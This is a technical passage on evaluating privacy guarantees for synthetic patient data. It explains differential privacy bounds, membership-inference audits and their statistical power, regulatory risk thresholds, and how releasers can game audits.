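*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, is a guide to evaluating such claims for practitioners of all backgrounds. It arranges the factors to consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describes "privacy hazards", which are common pitfalls in putting the mathematics into practice. The bugs above are examples of such pitfalls.

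NIST describes a hypothetical vendor that guarantees its software makes re-identification impossible. Differential privacy with an ε above zero does not guarantee this. A hospital that hears this claim should ask what ε and δ are, what counts as a change of one record, which steps the proof covers, and who has tested the code.

### Why audited ε is usually lower than proved ε

When the software works correctly, audits usually find an ε well below the proved limit. For example, the first one-run audit found an ε of at least 3.5 for a model with a proved limit of 8. The allowance for luck explains part of the difference, but other causes are possible.

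The attack may be weak, particularly in a one-run audit where the auditor can't see inside the model. In *UniAud*, Liu and Xiong (2025) train the model on an artificial matching task with unrelated canaries so that the canaries don't affect one another, and they judge each canary without ranking it against the others. On image and language models, their one-run audit did about as well as audits with thousands of runs. But the hospital doesn't plan to release a model trained on an artificial task, so this version tests the training software rather than the exposure of real patients. They also developed a version that trains the model on the artificial task and its real task together, which slightly reduces accuracy.

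Alternatively, the proof may be loose. Suppose training has 100 steps, and each adds enough noise to satisfy a Gaussian curve with μ = 0.1. If the hospital proves a separate ε for each step and adds them up, the total is about 45 at δ = 0.00001. An exact calculation gives a combined curve with μ = 1, which has an ε of 4.38 at the same δ. An audit that found an ε of at least 4 would be far below the first figure but close to the second, though the mechanism is the same. According to Annamalai and colleagues, audits of models trained on shuffled data have this problem because nobody has a tight analysis of shuffling.

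The proof may also assume an attacker who sees more than the hospital will publish. The standard proof for DP-SGD assumes the attacker sees the model after every training step, but the hospital might release only a table. Annamalai and colleagues say this assumption is often unrealistic, but that researchers have few ways to prove a better bound without it.

The hospital can run another audit in which the attacker sees every training step. If the audited ε rises from 0.5 to 7 against a proved limit of 8, the proof is nearly tight for the attacker it assumes. The earlier figure of 0.5 then depends on the hospital keeping the intermediate models secret and on nobody finding a better attack against the table. If the audited ε stays low, the attack may still be weak or the proof may be loose, and the audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

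Hafner and Sun suggest that a hospital could produce more useful data if it relaxed the proved limit based on realistic attackers. That may be reasonable, but the hospital would replace a guarantee with a judgement about what attackers can do.

### The same ε and δ, different leakage

Two mechanisms with the same proved ε and δ can also leak very different amounts. Here are two whose ε of 4.38 at δ = 0.00001 is exact, so loose proofs aren't the explanation:

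| | Randomised response | Gaussian, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ε at δ = 0.00001 | 4.38 | 4.38 |
| Correct guesses by the best attacker who must always guess | 98.8% | 69% |
| Highest TPR at an FPR of 1% | 80% | 9.2% |

An audit with 100 canaries could easily distinguish these two cases, because the best attack would get about 99 guesses right in one and 69 in the other. An audit can therefore add information even when the proof is correct. Kaissis and colleagues showed that the same problem arises in real training, where an engineer can weaken a model's protection without changing its reported ε and δ.

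Other summaries of privacy can also hide differences between mechanisms. Much DP-SGD software uses Rényi differential privacy, which limits a kind of average of the privacy loss. Zhu and colleagues compare a Gaussian mechanism with randomised response when both satisfy the same Rényi limit. At δ = 0.3, ε is 0.277 for the Gaussian mechanism but at least 0.471 for randomised response. These calculations for simple mechanisms don't show how much trained generators with the same ε and δ differ in practice.

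### Several releases and later processing

A proof also lets the hospital work out the combined risk of several releases. The simplest rule is to add the ε values and add the δ values. If the hospital publishes a new table every year, each with ε = 1 and δ = 0, five tables together have an ε of at most 5 for a patient who is in all of them. For Gaussian mechanisms, the combined μ grows with the square root of the number of releases. One table with μ = 0.5 allows a TPR of 3.4% at an FPR of 1%. Four such tables together allow 9.2%, and 16 allow 37%.

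Separate audits of the tables don't limit their combined risk. Suppose the hospital publishes a file of random digits one year and its patient list scrambled with those digits the next. Each file looks like noise, so each would pass any audit on its own, but anyone who has both can read the list. The hospital couldn't use differential privacy to prove a limit on the combined risk of these files, because the rule for adding up ε requires each release to be private even to someone who has seen the earlier ones. The hospital could audit both files together, but it would have to repeat the joint audit with every new release.

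The proof also holds whatever else the attacker knows, so Hafner and Sun's statement that DP-SGD doesn't account for attackers with other datasets is misleading. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, a release can multiply the insurer's odds that the applicant is a member by at most 2.7. Other data can still make the result more harmful. A release can raise the insurer's confidence from 10% to at most 23%, but if the insurer's own files have already made it 50% sure, the release can raise this to as much as 73%.

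The guarantee also holds whatever anyone does to the table afterwards, as long as they don't use the private data again. Researchers can merge the table with public records or train new models on it, and the same ε and δ still apply. But if the hospital checks the finished table against its patient files and, as an extra precaution, deletes any row that matches a real patient, it uses the private data again and the proof no longer covers the result. If the generator usually produces several rows like the applicant's and the published table has none, the insurer can guess that the hospital deleted them because the applicant was a patient.

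A hospital learns less about a table by auditing a processed version than by auditing the original. If an attack succeeds on a table rounded to whole numbers, the unrounded version must leak at least as much, because an attacker could round it and run the same attack. But if the attack fails on the rounded table, the unrounded one might still leak.

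## Where to set the acceptable membership-inference risk

The hospital has to decide how much membership-inference risk to accept before it audits its generator. Statistical methods can show what a proposed bound would allow, but they cannot determine whether that risk is acceptable. Suppose that publishing the synthetic table could raise the insurer's estimate of the chance that an applicant is in the cancer data from 1% to 2.7%. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the insurer would do with the information and how much good the published data would do.

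### From ε to an attacker's belief

If the bound is an ε, with δ = 0, the release can multiply an attacker's odds that someone is a member by at most e^ε. An attacker who believed beforehand that she was a member with probability p can therefore end up with a belief of at most

e^ε · p / (1 − p + e^ε · p).

Here are the results for several starting beliefs:

| Belief before the release | Highest belief, ε = 1 | Highest belief, ε = 5 | Highest belief, ε = 10 |
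|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 13% | 96% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 23% | 94% | 99.96% |
| 50% | 73% | 99.3% | 99.995% |

With ε = 5, the bound still protects people whom the attacker has little reason to suspect, but it gives almost no protection to someone the attacker already thinks has a 10% chance of being a member. With ε = 10, even an attacker who starts with an estimate of 1 in 100,000 can reach 18%. These are upper limits, and a generator with a proved ε of 10 may leak far less, but the hospital could not cite the bound as evidence that it does. If δ is above zero, there is also a small chance that the release will exceed these limits.

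The hospital can also work backwards. If b is the highest belief it is willing to allow, the largest acceptable ε is

ε = ln(b / (1 − b)) − ln(p / (1 − p)).

The hospital needs an ε of at most 2.4 to keep an attacker's belief that a record was in the training data from rising from 1% to above 10%. It needs an ε of at most 0.81 to keep that belief from rising from 10% to above 20%. The formula converts each pair of probabilities into an ε, but the hospital still has to supply both probabilities.

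An attacker's starting belief depends on how they pick targets. Most tests of attacks set it at 50%, but Xu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mace*, point out that it is usually much lower in practice. In a simulation based on data from Ottawa, Pilgram and colleagues drew a training set of 1,000 people from the city's 2,172 young people with HIV. An attacker who picks a target from those 2,172 starts at 46%, while one who picks from all 322,835 young people in the city starts at 0.31%. With ε = 1, the first attacker's belief can rise to 70% and the second's only to 0.84%. With ε = 5, they can rise to 99% and 32%.

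The attacker with the lower starting belief could still do more harm, because only that attacker would learn a diagnosis. The hospital should therefore calculate ε for each plausible attacker, with a separate limit on belief for each, and adopt the smallest value.

### Beliefs calculated from published averages

Without a proved ε, the attacker's final belief depends on how well they can interpret the release. *A Bayesian Approach to Membership Inference for Statistical Release* (Oakley, Stites and colleagues, 2026) calculates this belief for a dataset whose owner publishes only the average of each column. The attack compares two explanations of the averages. Either the target is in the dataset and the other records are random draws from the population, or every record is a random draw. The attack starts from a 50% belief that the target is a member and labels the target a member if the final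 odds exceed a threshold.

Suppose a clinic has ten patients and reports that one of them has a condition found in 1% of the population. An attacker's target has this condition. If she is a patient, the clinic reports exactly one case only if the other nine patients are free of it, which has probability 0.99⁹, or 91%. If she is not a patient, and all ten are random draws from the population, the probability of exactly one case is 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹, or 9.1%. The report therefore multiplies the odds that she is a patient by ten. An attacker who started at 50% would be 91% sure, and one who started at 1% would be 9.2% sure.

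Suppose the clinic also reports that one patient takes a drug that everyone with the condition takes and nobody else does. This adds no information, but an attacker who treats the two columns as independent would multiply the odds by ten again and become 99% sure. The older attacks that Oakley and colleagues tested make this mistake, while their own attack uses a model of how the columns depend on one another.

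On a standard test model of lung disease, their attack had an AUC of 0.763, compared with 0.652 and 0.628 for two older attacks. It kept this advantage when the attacker had to learn how the columns were related from only ten other records. On another test model, it did no better than the best older attack. The datasets were also tiny, with fewer records than columns, and all the attacks became less effective as the number of records grew.

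These results show that whether a release meets a limit on measured attack success depends on the attack used. If the owner of the lung disease data had set a limit of 0.7 on the AUC, the same release would have met it against the older attacks and exceeded it against the new one. To use such a limit, the hospital therefore has to state what it assumes the attacker knows, which it would not have to do for a limit on ε.

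### What each form of bound leaves out

Most bounds on attack results also limit only an average, which can hide a few badly exposed patients. Suppose a generator completely exposes some of the hospital's 10,000 patients and reveals nothing about the others. The table shows how many patients the generator could expose and still meet each bound:

| Bound | Patients completely exposed |
|---|---|
| ε = 1, δ = 0 | None |
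| ε = 1, δ = 0.0001 | 1 per release, on average |
| TPR at an FPR of 1% no higher than a model with ε = 1 could allow (2.7%) | About 170 |
| TPR of at most 3% at an FPR of 1% | About 200 |
| Attacker's advantage of at most 5% | 500 |
| AUC of at most 0.55 | 1,000 |

Keinan and colleagues' example of a mechanism that publishes one randomly chosen record fits the second row. The chance of picking any particular patient is 1 in 10,000, which δ permits, but every release exposes somebody. The hospital should therefore set δ far below one divided by the number of patients. With δ = 0, no patient can be completely exposed, but a large ε still allows every patient to be almost completely exposed.

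If the TPR is limited at only one FPR, the attacker can choose a different FPR. In the example with 200 exposed patients, the insurer could accuse only those patients and find 2% of the members with no false positives. If the hospital also limited the TPR to 0.3% at an FPR of 0.1%, the generator could expose only about 20 patients. Stricter limits reduce the number further, but testing them requires more non-members.

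Xu and colleagues define an attacker's advantage as twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one. When half the test records are members, this equals TPR − FPR, and blind guessing gives an advantage of zero. With other proportions, this measure can be misleading. If only 1% of the records are members, an attacker who ignores the release and calls every record a non-member is right 99% of the time, which gives an advantage of 98%. Xu and colleagues offer more general measures for such cases.

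An AUC limit can look much stricter than it is. A generator could meet a limit of 0.55 while completely exposing a tenth of the patients, even though that limit seems much stricter than requiring ε = 1, which can allow an AUC as high as 0.73.

The hospital could instead require its generator to leak no more than a model trained with differential privacy. If it runs the same attacks on both, luck in picking the best attack should inflate both results similarly. But a generator can match the private model's results without its guarantee. In the benchmark by Ward and colleagues, N-Flow would pass a comparison with PATE-GAN at an FPR of 1%, although it has no privacy mechanism and a better attack might expose its training data. The private model may also be faulty. Ganev and colleagues found faults in all six versions of PATE-GAN they audited.

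### Finding the most exposed patients

Real generators expose some people much more than others. To measure one person's risk, researchers can train the generator many times, as in a many-run audit, and calculate an AUC for her record alone. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) reports such AUCs for 1,000 records from Adult, a standard census dataset, with the generator BayNet. The AUC was at least 0.8 for 54 records and at least 0.6 for 200, even though all the synthetic datasets had passed distance-based privacy checks. If the other 800 records had an AUC of 0.5, the average could be around 0.55.

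Testing every record this way takes a lot of computation, so researchers often try to pick out the vulnerable ones first. *Achilles' Heels* (2023) proposes a way to do this and compares it with random selection and two simpler rules. Each method picked ten records for every combination of two census datasets and two generators. Attacks on the records picked by the new method had an AUC 7.2 percentage points higher on average than attacks on those picked by the other methods. In one case, the median AUC was 18.6 points higher.

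The method still misses many vulnerable people. *The DCR Delusion* used it to select 100 of the 1,000 census records, so it missed at least 100 of the 200 with an AUC of at least 0.6. Pilgram and colleagues recommend calculating risk for all records instead of a preselected group, because nobody can reliably tell in advance who is most exposed. That is good advice for a hospital that wants to know its highest risk. A preselected group can still show that a generator breaks its bound, since one badly exposed patient is enough.

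Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines, in *The search for better empirical privacy metrics*, distinguish attacks on typical people, on members of a particular subgroup, and on records designed to be as vulnerable as possible. They found that attacks on the designed records were much more successful. For example, some generators take the list of possible values from the real data, so an attacker can tell that a record was included if its unique value appears in the output. A hospital that cannot bound the risk for every conceivable record could at least set the same limit for patients with rare cancers as for everyone else, and measure the two groups separately.

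Averaging over datasets can also hide risk. A patient with a rare cancer stands out if nobody else in the training data has it, but much less if ten others do. The usual test draws a new set of other patients for each training run, so it averages over these situations. If a record had an AUC of 1 with one dataset in five and 0.5 with the rest, for example, the average would be only 0.6. *Lost in the Averages* (2024) instead keeps the dataset fixed and varies only the model's random starting weights. By this measure, the usual test wrongly classified a substantial number of records as low risk.

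The hospital will publish a table based on a particular dataset, so it should bound the risk for that dataset. Hafner and Sun make the related point that an attacker is weaker when uncertain about the other training records. A test that varies those records therefore understates the risk from an attacker who knows them.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a data owner could use estimates of individual risk to remove the most exposed people and retrain the model. This may help, but the hospital would have to measure everyone's risk again, because removing one of two patients with the same rare cancer may make the other stand out more.

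### How much harm membership can do

The same level of membership risk can be harmless for one dataset and dangerous for another. A national register of births contains nearly everyone born in the country, so learning that someone born there is in it reveals almost nothing. Pilgram and colleagues describe a vaccine trial in which an opponent of vaccination tries to find out who took part. Membership would suggest that participants support vaccination, and the attacker might harm them for it.

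In its *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024), the European Medicines Agency asks drug companies whether any identifying details in clinical trial reports needed special consideration because they were sensitive. It defines sensitive information as anything about an identifiable person that could cause significant emotional, social or financial harm if disclosed. Its examples include psychiatric disorders, substance use and suicide.

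A hospital could reflect these differences by limiting how sure a release can make an attacker that someone is in each dataset. Suppose it sets the limit at 5% for addiction data and 30% for general patient data. If the attacker starts out 1% sure in both cases, the largest acceptable ε is 1.65 for the addiction data and 3.75 for the general data. Patients might reasonably argue for lower limits, and the calculation doesn't determine which limits are right.

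Even when membership is harmless, other disclosures may matter, such as a mother's medical complications in a birth register. Pilgram and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring how accurately an attacker can infer sensitive details about members, and comparing this with the accuracy for people not in the training data. A small ε limits both kinds of disclosure, but limiting the success of particular membership attacks may not.

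### Official thresholds

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains when an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, which would put it outside EU data protection law. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set, or of obtaining it through queries, is "insignificant for any data subject". Regulators should consider all the means that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

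The opinion gives no number for "insignificant" and sets no separate limit on membership inference. It lists membership inference among the attacks a developer might test, along with attempts to reconstruct training records or make the model repeat them. The standard applies to every person in the data, so a low average AUC would not be enough to meet it. Regulators may expect different levels of testing for a public model and one that only employees can use. A model that fails the standard is not automatically illegal, but its owner has to comply with data protection law when using it.

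Drug companies must anonymise their clinical reports before the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes them, and the EMA advises a maximum re-identification risk of 0.09. A person's risk is one divided by the number of people who share the same identifying characteristics, such as age group, sex and region, so the limit corresponds to groups of about 11 people. The limit applies to the most identifiable person, and a company may choose a different threshold if it can justify the choice. Health Canada encourages the same limit, according to the EMA's 2024 instructions.

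Even this threshold requires judgement, because the company has to decide which population to count. It may count only the people in its own trial, or include those in similar trials or everyone in a geographic area. Suppose a woman is the only person of her age and region in the trial, but one of 20 such patients across similar trials. Her risk is 100% by the first count and 5% by the second.

The 0.09 limit concerns re-identification, which means matching a record to a named person, so a hospital should not use it as a limit on membership inference. A row of fully synthetic data does not belong to any real patient, so there is no group of matching patients to count in the same way. The limit also does not work as a general ceiling on an attacker's belief. For an attacker who starts at 1%, a ceiling of 9% would allow an ε of about 2.3. But the attacker who picks from Ottawa's HIV-positive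 young people starts at 46%, which is already far above the ceiling before the hospital publishes anything.

### The experts' proposed limit of 0.2

The closest thing to an expert threshold for membership inference comes from a panel that Pilgram and colleagues convened in a project led by Khaled El Emam. Thirteen privacy experts rated 11 recommendations over three rounds and reached agreement on ten. The panel's consensus on the other recommendation, the only one that gave a numerical limit on membership risk, was that it was uncertain.

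The proposed limit uses the F1 score, which combines an attack's TPR with its precision, the share of its accusations that are correct:

F1 = 2 · precision · TPR / (precision + TPR).

An attacker can get a high F1 score without using the synthetic data if most of the targets are members. The panel therefore recommended measuring the improvement over such an attacker, whose score is F_naive:

F_rel = (F1 − F_naive) / (1 − F_naive).

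The proposal was to start from an F_rel of 0.2, then raise or lower it depending on the sensitivity of the data, the potential harm, and whether people had received proper notice and given consent. Several earlier papers had used this figure. Some panellists objected to any default value, because organisations might adopt it without considering their own circumstances. Others saw too little evidence for 0.2 in particular.

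Their caution seems justified, because a limit of 0.2 can permit a lot of exposure. Suppose that 10% of an attacker's targets are members, and that an attacker who ignores the synthetic data labels every target a member. F_naive is then 0.18. An attack that correctly identified 2,000 of the hospital's 10,000 patients, without any false positives, would have an F1 score of 0.33 and an F_rel of only 0.19. If half the targets were members, as in most published tests, an attack could identify more than half of the members without error and stay below the limit.

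The panel agreed that ε is not an adequate measure of disclosure risk unless it is close to zero, though two of the thirteen experts were unsure. Pilgram and colleagues note that researchers have described values from 0.1 to nearly 10 as low, reasonable or acceptable, and that some real applications have used more than 18. The panel's conclusion is fair for ε = 10, which puts almost no limit on the actual risk. It is too strong for ε = 1, which guarantees that an attacker who initially gives a 1% chance that someone's record was in the training data cannot raise that estimate above 2.7%.

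Here is how the three sets of thresholds compare:

| Source | Threshold | Type of risk | Whose risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDPB | "Insignificant" likelihood, with no number | Extraction and identification, with membership inference as one possible test | Every person in the training data |
| EMA | 0.09, unless the company justifies another value | Re-identification | The most identifiable person |
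| Pilgram and colleagues | F_rel of 0.2, proposed but not agreed | Membership inference | The attacker's targets as a group |

Both numerical thresholds rely partly on precedent, which shows what organisations have accepted before but not whether they were right to. Pilgram and colleagues deliberately chose technical experts and did not include patient representatives or members of ethics committees. Such experts are well placed to choose how to measure risk, but a hospital should involve its patients in deciding how much risk is acceptable.

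## Whether passing an audit justifies release

Suppose the hospital has set its risk bound, attacked its generator, and found too little evidence to reject the bound. Its managers now want to publish the table. Their argument is simple:

1. A generator that satisfies the privacy hypothesis carries an acceptable risk.
2. The audit did not reject the hypothesis.
3. Publishing the table is therefore acceptable.

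Passing an audit doesn't by itself justify release, because an audit can fail to reject a false privacy claim when the evidence is thin. The case for release also requires that the audit had adequate power to detect violations large enough to matter, and that its attacks were at least as strong as those a real attacker would use.

### Power and attack strength

Adding canaries can increase an audit's power only against leaks its attack can detect, so the hospital has to defend the two premises separately.

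Cebere and colleagues prove that an audit can have no power when the known members and known non-members come from populations that don't overlap, for example when all the members were treated before 2020 and all the non-members after. For any two such populations, there is a mechanism that has no finite ε, yet a valid audit will almost never reject it.

Whether a synthetic dataset passes a test can also be unrelated to how much it leaks. *The DCR Delusion* generated more than 10,000 synthetic datasets using nine combinations of dataset and generator. In seven of the nine, every dataset passed the distance-based tests that companies commonly use. Membership inference worked about equally well on the datasets that passed and those that failed.

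Attack strength is harder to establish. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) adapted its attacks to each of five defences, aimed them at the most vulnerable records, and found about ten times as much leakage as a standard evaluation. Haney and colleagues successfully attacked every combination of dataset and generator they tried, including many that open-source privacy metrics had classified as safe. They expect a skilled person to do better than any automated suite of attacks.

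Researchers often conclude from a failed attack that a release is safe. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) tested synthetic behavioural health data, generated with ε = 10, with one distance-based attack on eight records. Most of the results were close to chance, and the paper concludes that the data "effectively prevents membership inference attacks". One simple attack on eight records cannot support that conclusion. The paper also treats a worse-than-chance result on one record as reassuring, but if an attack were reliably worse than chance, an attacker could reverse its guesses and do better than chance.

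### When a failed search is informative

Amin and colleagues accept that an audit can only disprove the claim that a release is safe. They argue that failing to reject a small ε is still "quite informative" if the auditor finds few concrete disclosures and has tested the kinds of disclosure that matter in practice.

This is a good reply when the concern is verbatim copying, because the hospital has the table and can count the copies. If it searches the table for every patient's phone number and finds three, no future attack will find more in it.

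But a low count of copied details may only mean that there was little to copy. The *New York Times* comments in Amin and colleagues' study contained just 35 personal details that belonged to a single person, compared with about 33,000 in the job postings. If none of the 35 had reappeared in the synthetic text, the generator could still have been copying up to 15% of such details, at 95% confidence, because only about 18 of them would have been in the training half. For the job postings, the same result would have limited the rate to about 0.02%.

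It is also hard to know whether an audit tested the disclosures that matter. For the rewritten tweets, the search for personal details gave a lower bound on ε of 0, but a comparison by meaning gave 5.01. For the *Times* comments, the bounds were 0 and 5.28. An auditor who cared only about phone numbers and addresses could reasonably have passed both datasets, but one who had promised to limit membership inference could not, because that promise covers every way a record might affect the output. In such cases, the audit supports a narrower statement, such as "we found little copying of personal details".

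### Reversing the null hypothesis

In audits like those of Steinke and colleagues, the null hypothesis is that the claimed bound holds, so weak evidence favours release. The hospital could instead take "the risk exceeds the bound" as its null hypothesis and publish only if it can reject that, in which case weak evidence would block release.

Researchers use an equivalence test to show that two treatments have nearly the same effect. They choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and try to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large. The standard method runs two one-sided tests, one for each direction. *Equivalence Testing Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) studies a version that adds noise to protect the people in the data. In one comparison, the ordinary test almost always declared equivalence, but the noisy version did so only when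 the privacy parameter ε was 1 or more. The noise weakened the evidence and so made equivalence harder to show.

The hospital can reverse the null hypothesis only when it concerns the success of a particular attack. It can't do this for ε, because Gilbert and McMillan's theorem rules out a general test that certifies differential privacy with δ = 0.

### Fifty-two correct guesses out of 100

Suppose half of 100 canaries are members, and the hospital's attack guesses 52 of the 100 correctly. Blind guessing does at least this well 38% of the time, so the audit can't reject the hypothesis that the attack is no better than chance. Rejecting it would have required at least 59 correct guesses.

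The 95% upper limit on the attack's long-run accuracy is about 61%. If the long-run accuracy were any higher, a score of 52 or less would occur less than 5% of the time. An accuracy of 61% is not negligible, because an attack would reach it if the generator completely exposed about a fifth of the canaries and revealed nothing about the others.

Now suppose the hospital wants to show that the accuracy is below 55%. With 100 guesses, it could do this only if the attack got 46 or fewer right, which would happen just 24% of the time even if the generator leaked nothing. For an 80% chance of success when the true accuracy is 50%, it needs about

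n = ((1.645 + 0.842) · 0.5 / 0.05)² ≈ 620

guesses. Here 1.645 corresponds to the 5% error rate, 0.842 to the 80% power, 0.5 is the standard deviation of a single guess, and 0.05 is the distance from 50% to the margin. With 620 guesses, the hospital can publish if 320 or fewer are correct. If it also wants to rule out accuracies below 45%, which an attacker could exploit by reversing the guesses, it needs about 860.

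A margin of 55% would still allow complete exposure of a tenth of the patients. Lowering it to 51% would require 25 times as many guesses, or about 15,500.

The reversed test is less demanding when the bound is looser. If the hospital tests the accuracy limit for ε = 1, which is 73.1%, 100 guesses can lead to three outcomes:

| Correct guesses | Usual audit | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| 65 or fewer | Accepts the bound | Shows that this attack's accuracy is below 73.1% |
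| 66 to 80 | Accepts the bound | Inconclusive, so the hospital does not publish |
| 81 or more | Rejects the bound | The hospital does not publish |

The earlier score of 75 falls in the middle row. The usual audit would let the hospital publish, but the reversed test would not.

However many guesses the hospital collects, the upper limit applies only to the attack it used. An attack based on distances might be right exactly half the time even if one based on sequences of digits could identify nearly every member.

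The calculation also assumes independent guesses, and the argument that solved this problem for one-run audits doesn't help here. That argument limits how often a private generator can produce a high score, but a reversed test needs a limit on how often a leaky generator can produce a low one. For example, a generator might expose everyone in half its runs and nobody in the rest. An attack on it would have an average accuracy of 75%, but in half of all one-run audits it would do no better than chance, and the hospital would publish. A claim about the mechanism therefore requires many independent runs. After a single run, with test records drawn at random, the result applies only to that run's table.

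### The 2021 medical-data test

Mendelevitch and Lesh (2021) proposed a reversed test without a margin in *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data*, which evaluates a generator developed by Syntegra.

The test splits the patients into two random halves, trains a generator on each, and produces two synthetic tables. For each patient, it finds the table with the record closest to hers and guesses that she was in the half used to train that table's generator. It then repeats the process with new random splits. The design is sensible because every patient is a member for one table and a non-member for the other. A patient with an ordinary record will have close neighbours in both tables, so having such a record does not bias the guess.

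Mendelevitch and Lesh take as their null hypothesis that P, the probability of a correct guess, is not 1/2, and say that rejecting it with a p-value below 0.05 would be powerful evidence of privacy. The problem is that no amount of data can rule out every value other than 1/2, since P might be 0.5001. A test that rejected the null hypothesis 80% of the time when P was exactly 1/2 would reject it almost as often when P was 0.5001, where the null hypothesis is true and a valid test would reject it at most 5% of the time. A valid test can therefore reject it at most 5% of the time even when the attack is pure guesswork.

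A margin solves this. The null hypothesis could be that P is at least 55% or at most 45%, which separates it from the result the hospital hopes to show.

Without a margin, someone who follows the paper's instructions could reach the opposite of the intended conclusion. Standard software tests the hypothesis that P equals 1/2 and gives a small p-value when the attack works. If the attack guessed correctly 75 times out of 100, the p-value would be far below 0.05, and the paper's rule would label the data "very low disclosure risk".

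Mendelevitch and Lesh also say that success in their test "precludes any identity or information disclosure". Even with a margin, success would show only that one distance-based attack does poorly on average. They report no outcome for this test in their results section.

Another of the paper's privacy tests shows that a summary score can leave out signs of risk. On data from a heart failure trial, a distance-based attack had a risk score of 0.28%, far below the paper's limit of 20%. The score is twice the amount by which the attack's precision exceeds 50%, measured at the first threshold that catches at least half the members. At a stricter threshold, precision reached 65% in some tests, which would have scored 30%. It fell below 50% in others, so the high value may have been due to chance. But a score measured only at a loose threshold could not have detected a small group of badly exposed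 patients.

### Retrying, moving the bound and releasing more

Even a sound test can fail if the hospital retrains after each failed audit and publishes at the first pass. Suppose the bound is ε = 1 and the generator is randomised response with ε = 1.5. An audit with 100 guesses at ψ = 0.95 catches this violation 64% of the time, so the hospital's chance of publishing is 36% with one attempt, 74% with up to three and 89% with up to five. The stated accuracy level still holds, because extra attempts only make it easier for a sound generator to pass, but the test's power to catch a violation falls sharply.

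Retries also undermine a reversed test. If each attempt has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a leaky generator, five independent attempts have a 23% chance of clearing it at least once. The hospital could plan for five attempts and test each at the 1% level. If engineers add noise between attempts, a later pass may well be justified, but readers still need to know about the earlier failures.

Choosing the bound after seeing the results makes the usual audit impossible to fail. With 75 correct guesses out of 100, the hospital could claim that its bound had been ε = 1 and pass. With 100 correct, it could claim ε = 4 and still pass.

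A hospital might also audit one table and then let researchers generate as many as they like. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, reviewed twelve companies that sell synthetic data software. Five did not offer differential privacy and relied on similarity tests to support their privacy claims. Under such tests, a hundred passing tables count as no riskier than one. A hospital that plans to offer unlimited tables should audit the trained model, with an attacker who can query it freely.

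Some companies also let customers run the privacy test on each new table, and the results leak information about the training data. An attacker can test a table twice, with and without the target's record. If the reported share of exact matches with the training data changes, the target's record was in that data. In Ganev and De Cristofaro's experiments, this attack took two queries and less than a second, and it was always right. A more elaborate attack reconstructed between 78% and 100% of the outliers in the training data. Training the generator with differential privacy does not prevent these attacks, because the test reads the private records directly.

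### Releasers who gain from a pass

A company that profits from passing has a reason to choose a weak audit. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) analyses a similar problem in drug regulation. In one example, a company pays $10 million for a trial that approves an ineffective drug 5% of the time and an effective one 80% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million. If companies then tested 20 times as many ineffective drugs as effective ones, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective. Lowering the rate at which ineffective drugs are approved to 0.5% would make testing them unprofitable again.

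In general, a vendor can't expect to profit from submitting a generator it knows is leaky if the chance of passing is at most the cost of the audit divided by the value of approval. If an audit costs $50,000 and a pass is worth $2 million, that limit is 2.5%. Under the usual audit, a leaky generator can easily have a better-than-even chance of passing, which is far above the limit.

The choice of null hypothesis also affects how much data a vendor wants to collect. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) argues that companies decide whether to run a trial, and how large to make it, partly based on the regulator's threshold. A vendor with a leaky generator benefits from using few canaries under the usual null hypothesis, while a vendor with a sound generator benefits from using many under the reversed one.

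A vendor might also keep testing until the results look good. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to make bluffing unprofitable even then. The method uses e-values, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) compares to the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if that hypothesis is true.

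Here is such a game for the null hypothesis that an attack is right at least 55% of the time. The vendor starts with one point. Each wrong guess by the attack multiplies its total by 10/9, and each correct guess multiplies it by 10/11. If the attack is right exactly 55% of the time, the average multiplier is

0.45 · (10/9) + 0.55 · (10/11) = 1,

so the vendor can't expect to gain. The chance that its total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long it plays. If the attack is only guessing, the total reaches 20 after about 600 guesses on average. For the vendor with a $50,000 audit and a $2 million prize, a regulator could require 40 points.

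Chugg and colleagues also allow rewards in stages. When the null hypothesis is true, a reward worth r at a total of a points has an expected value of at most r/a, and these bounds must add up to no more than the entry fee. For example, the regulator could let approved researchers use the model at 20 points and allow public release at 40. If the first stage is worth $500,000 to the vendor and the second another $1 million, each would use $25,000 of the $50,000 fee.

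Rules that permit release after a passed audit fail if the vendor chooses the attack, because a generator that leaks membership information will look safe against a weak one. Someone who doesn't benefit from the release should choose the attacks and have enough access to tailor them to the generator.

### Weighing the two mistakes

If a hospital publishes a table that leaks patient information, the exposure is permanent because nobody can recall every copy. Withholding a safe table delays research, but the hospital can often collect more evidence and try again. The amount of evidence required for release should depend on how bad each mistake would be.

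Let q be the probability, given everything the hospital knows, that its generator violates the bound. To minimise the expected cost, it should publish if

q < cost of wrongful refusal / (cost of wrongful refusal + cost of wrongful release).

If a wrongful release is nine times as costly, the hospital should publish only if q is below 10%.

The following table compares several rules for 1,000 generators, half of which violate the bound. The usual audit wrongly rejects 5% of sound generators, and the reversed test wrongly clears 5% of violating ones. The less serious mistake counts as one unit.

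| Rule | Wrongful releases | Wrongful refusals | Cost if release errors are 9 times worse | Cost if errors are equal | Cost if refusal errors are 9 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 500 | 0 | 4,500 | 500 | 500 |
| Usual audit, power 0.3 | 350 | 25 | 3,175 | 375 | 575 |
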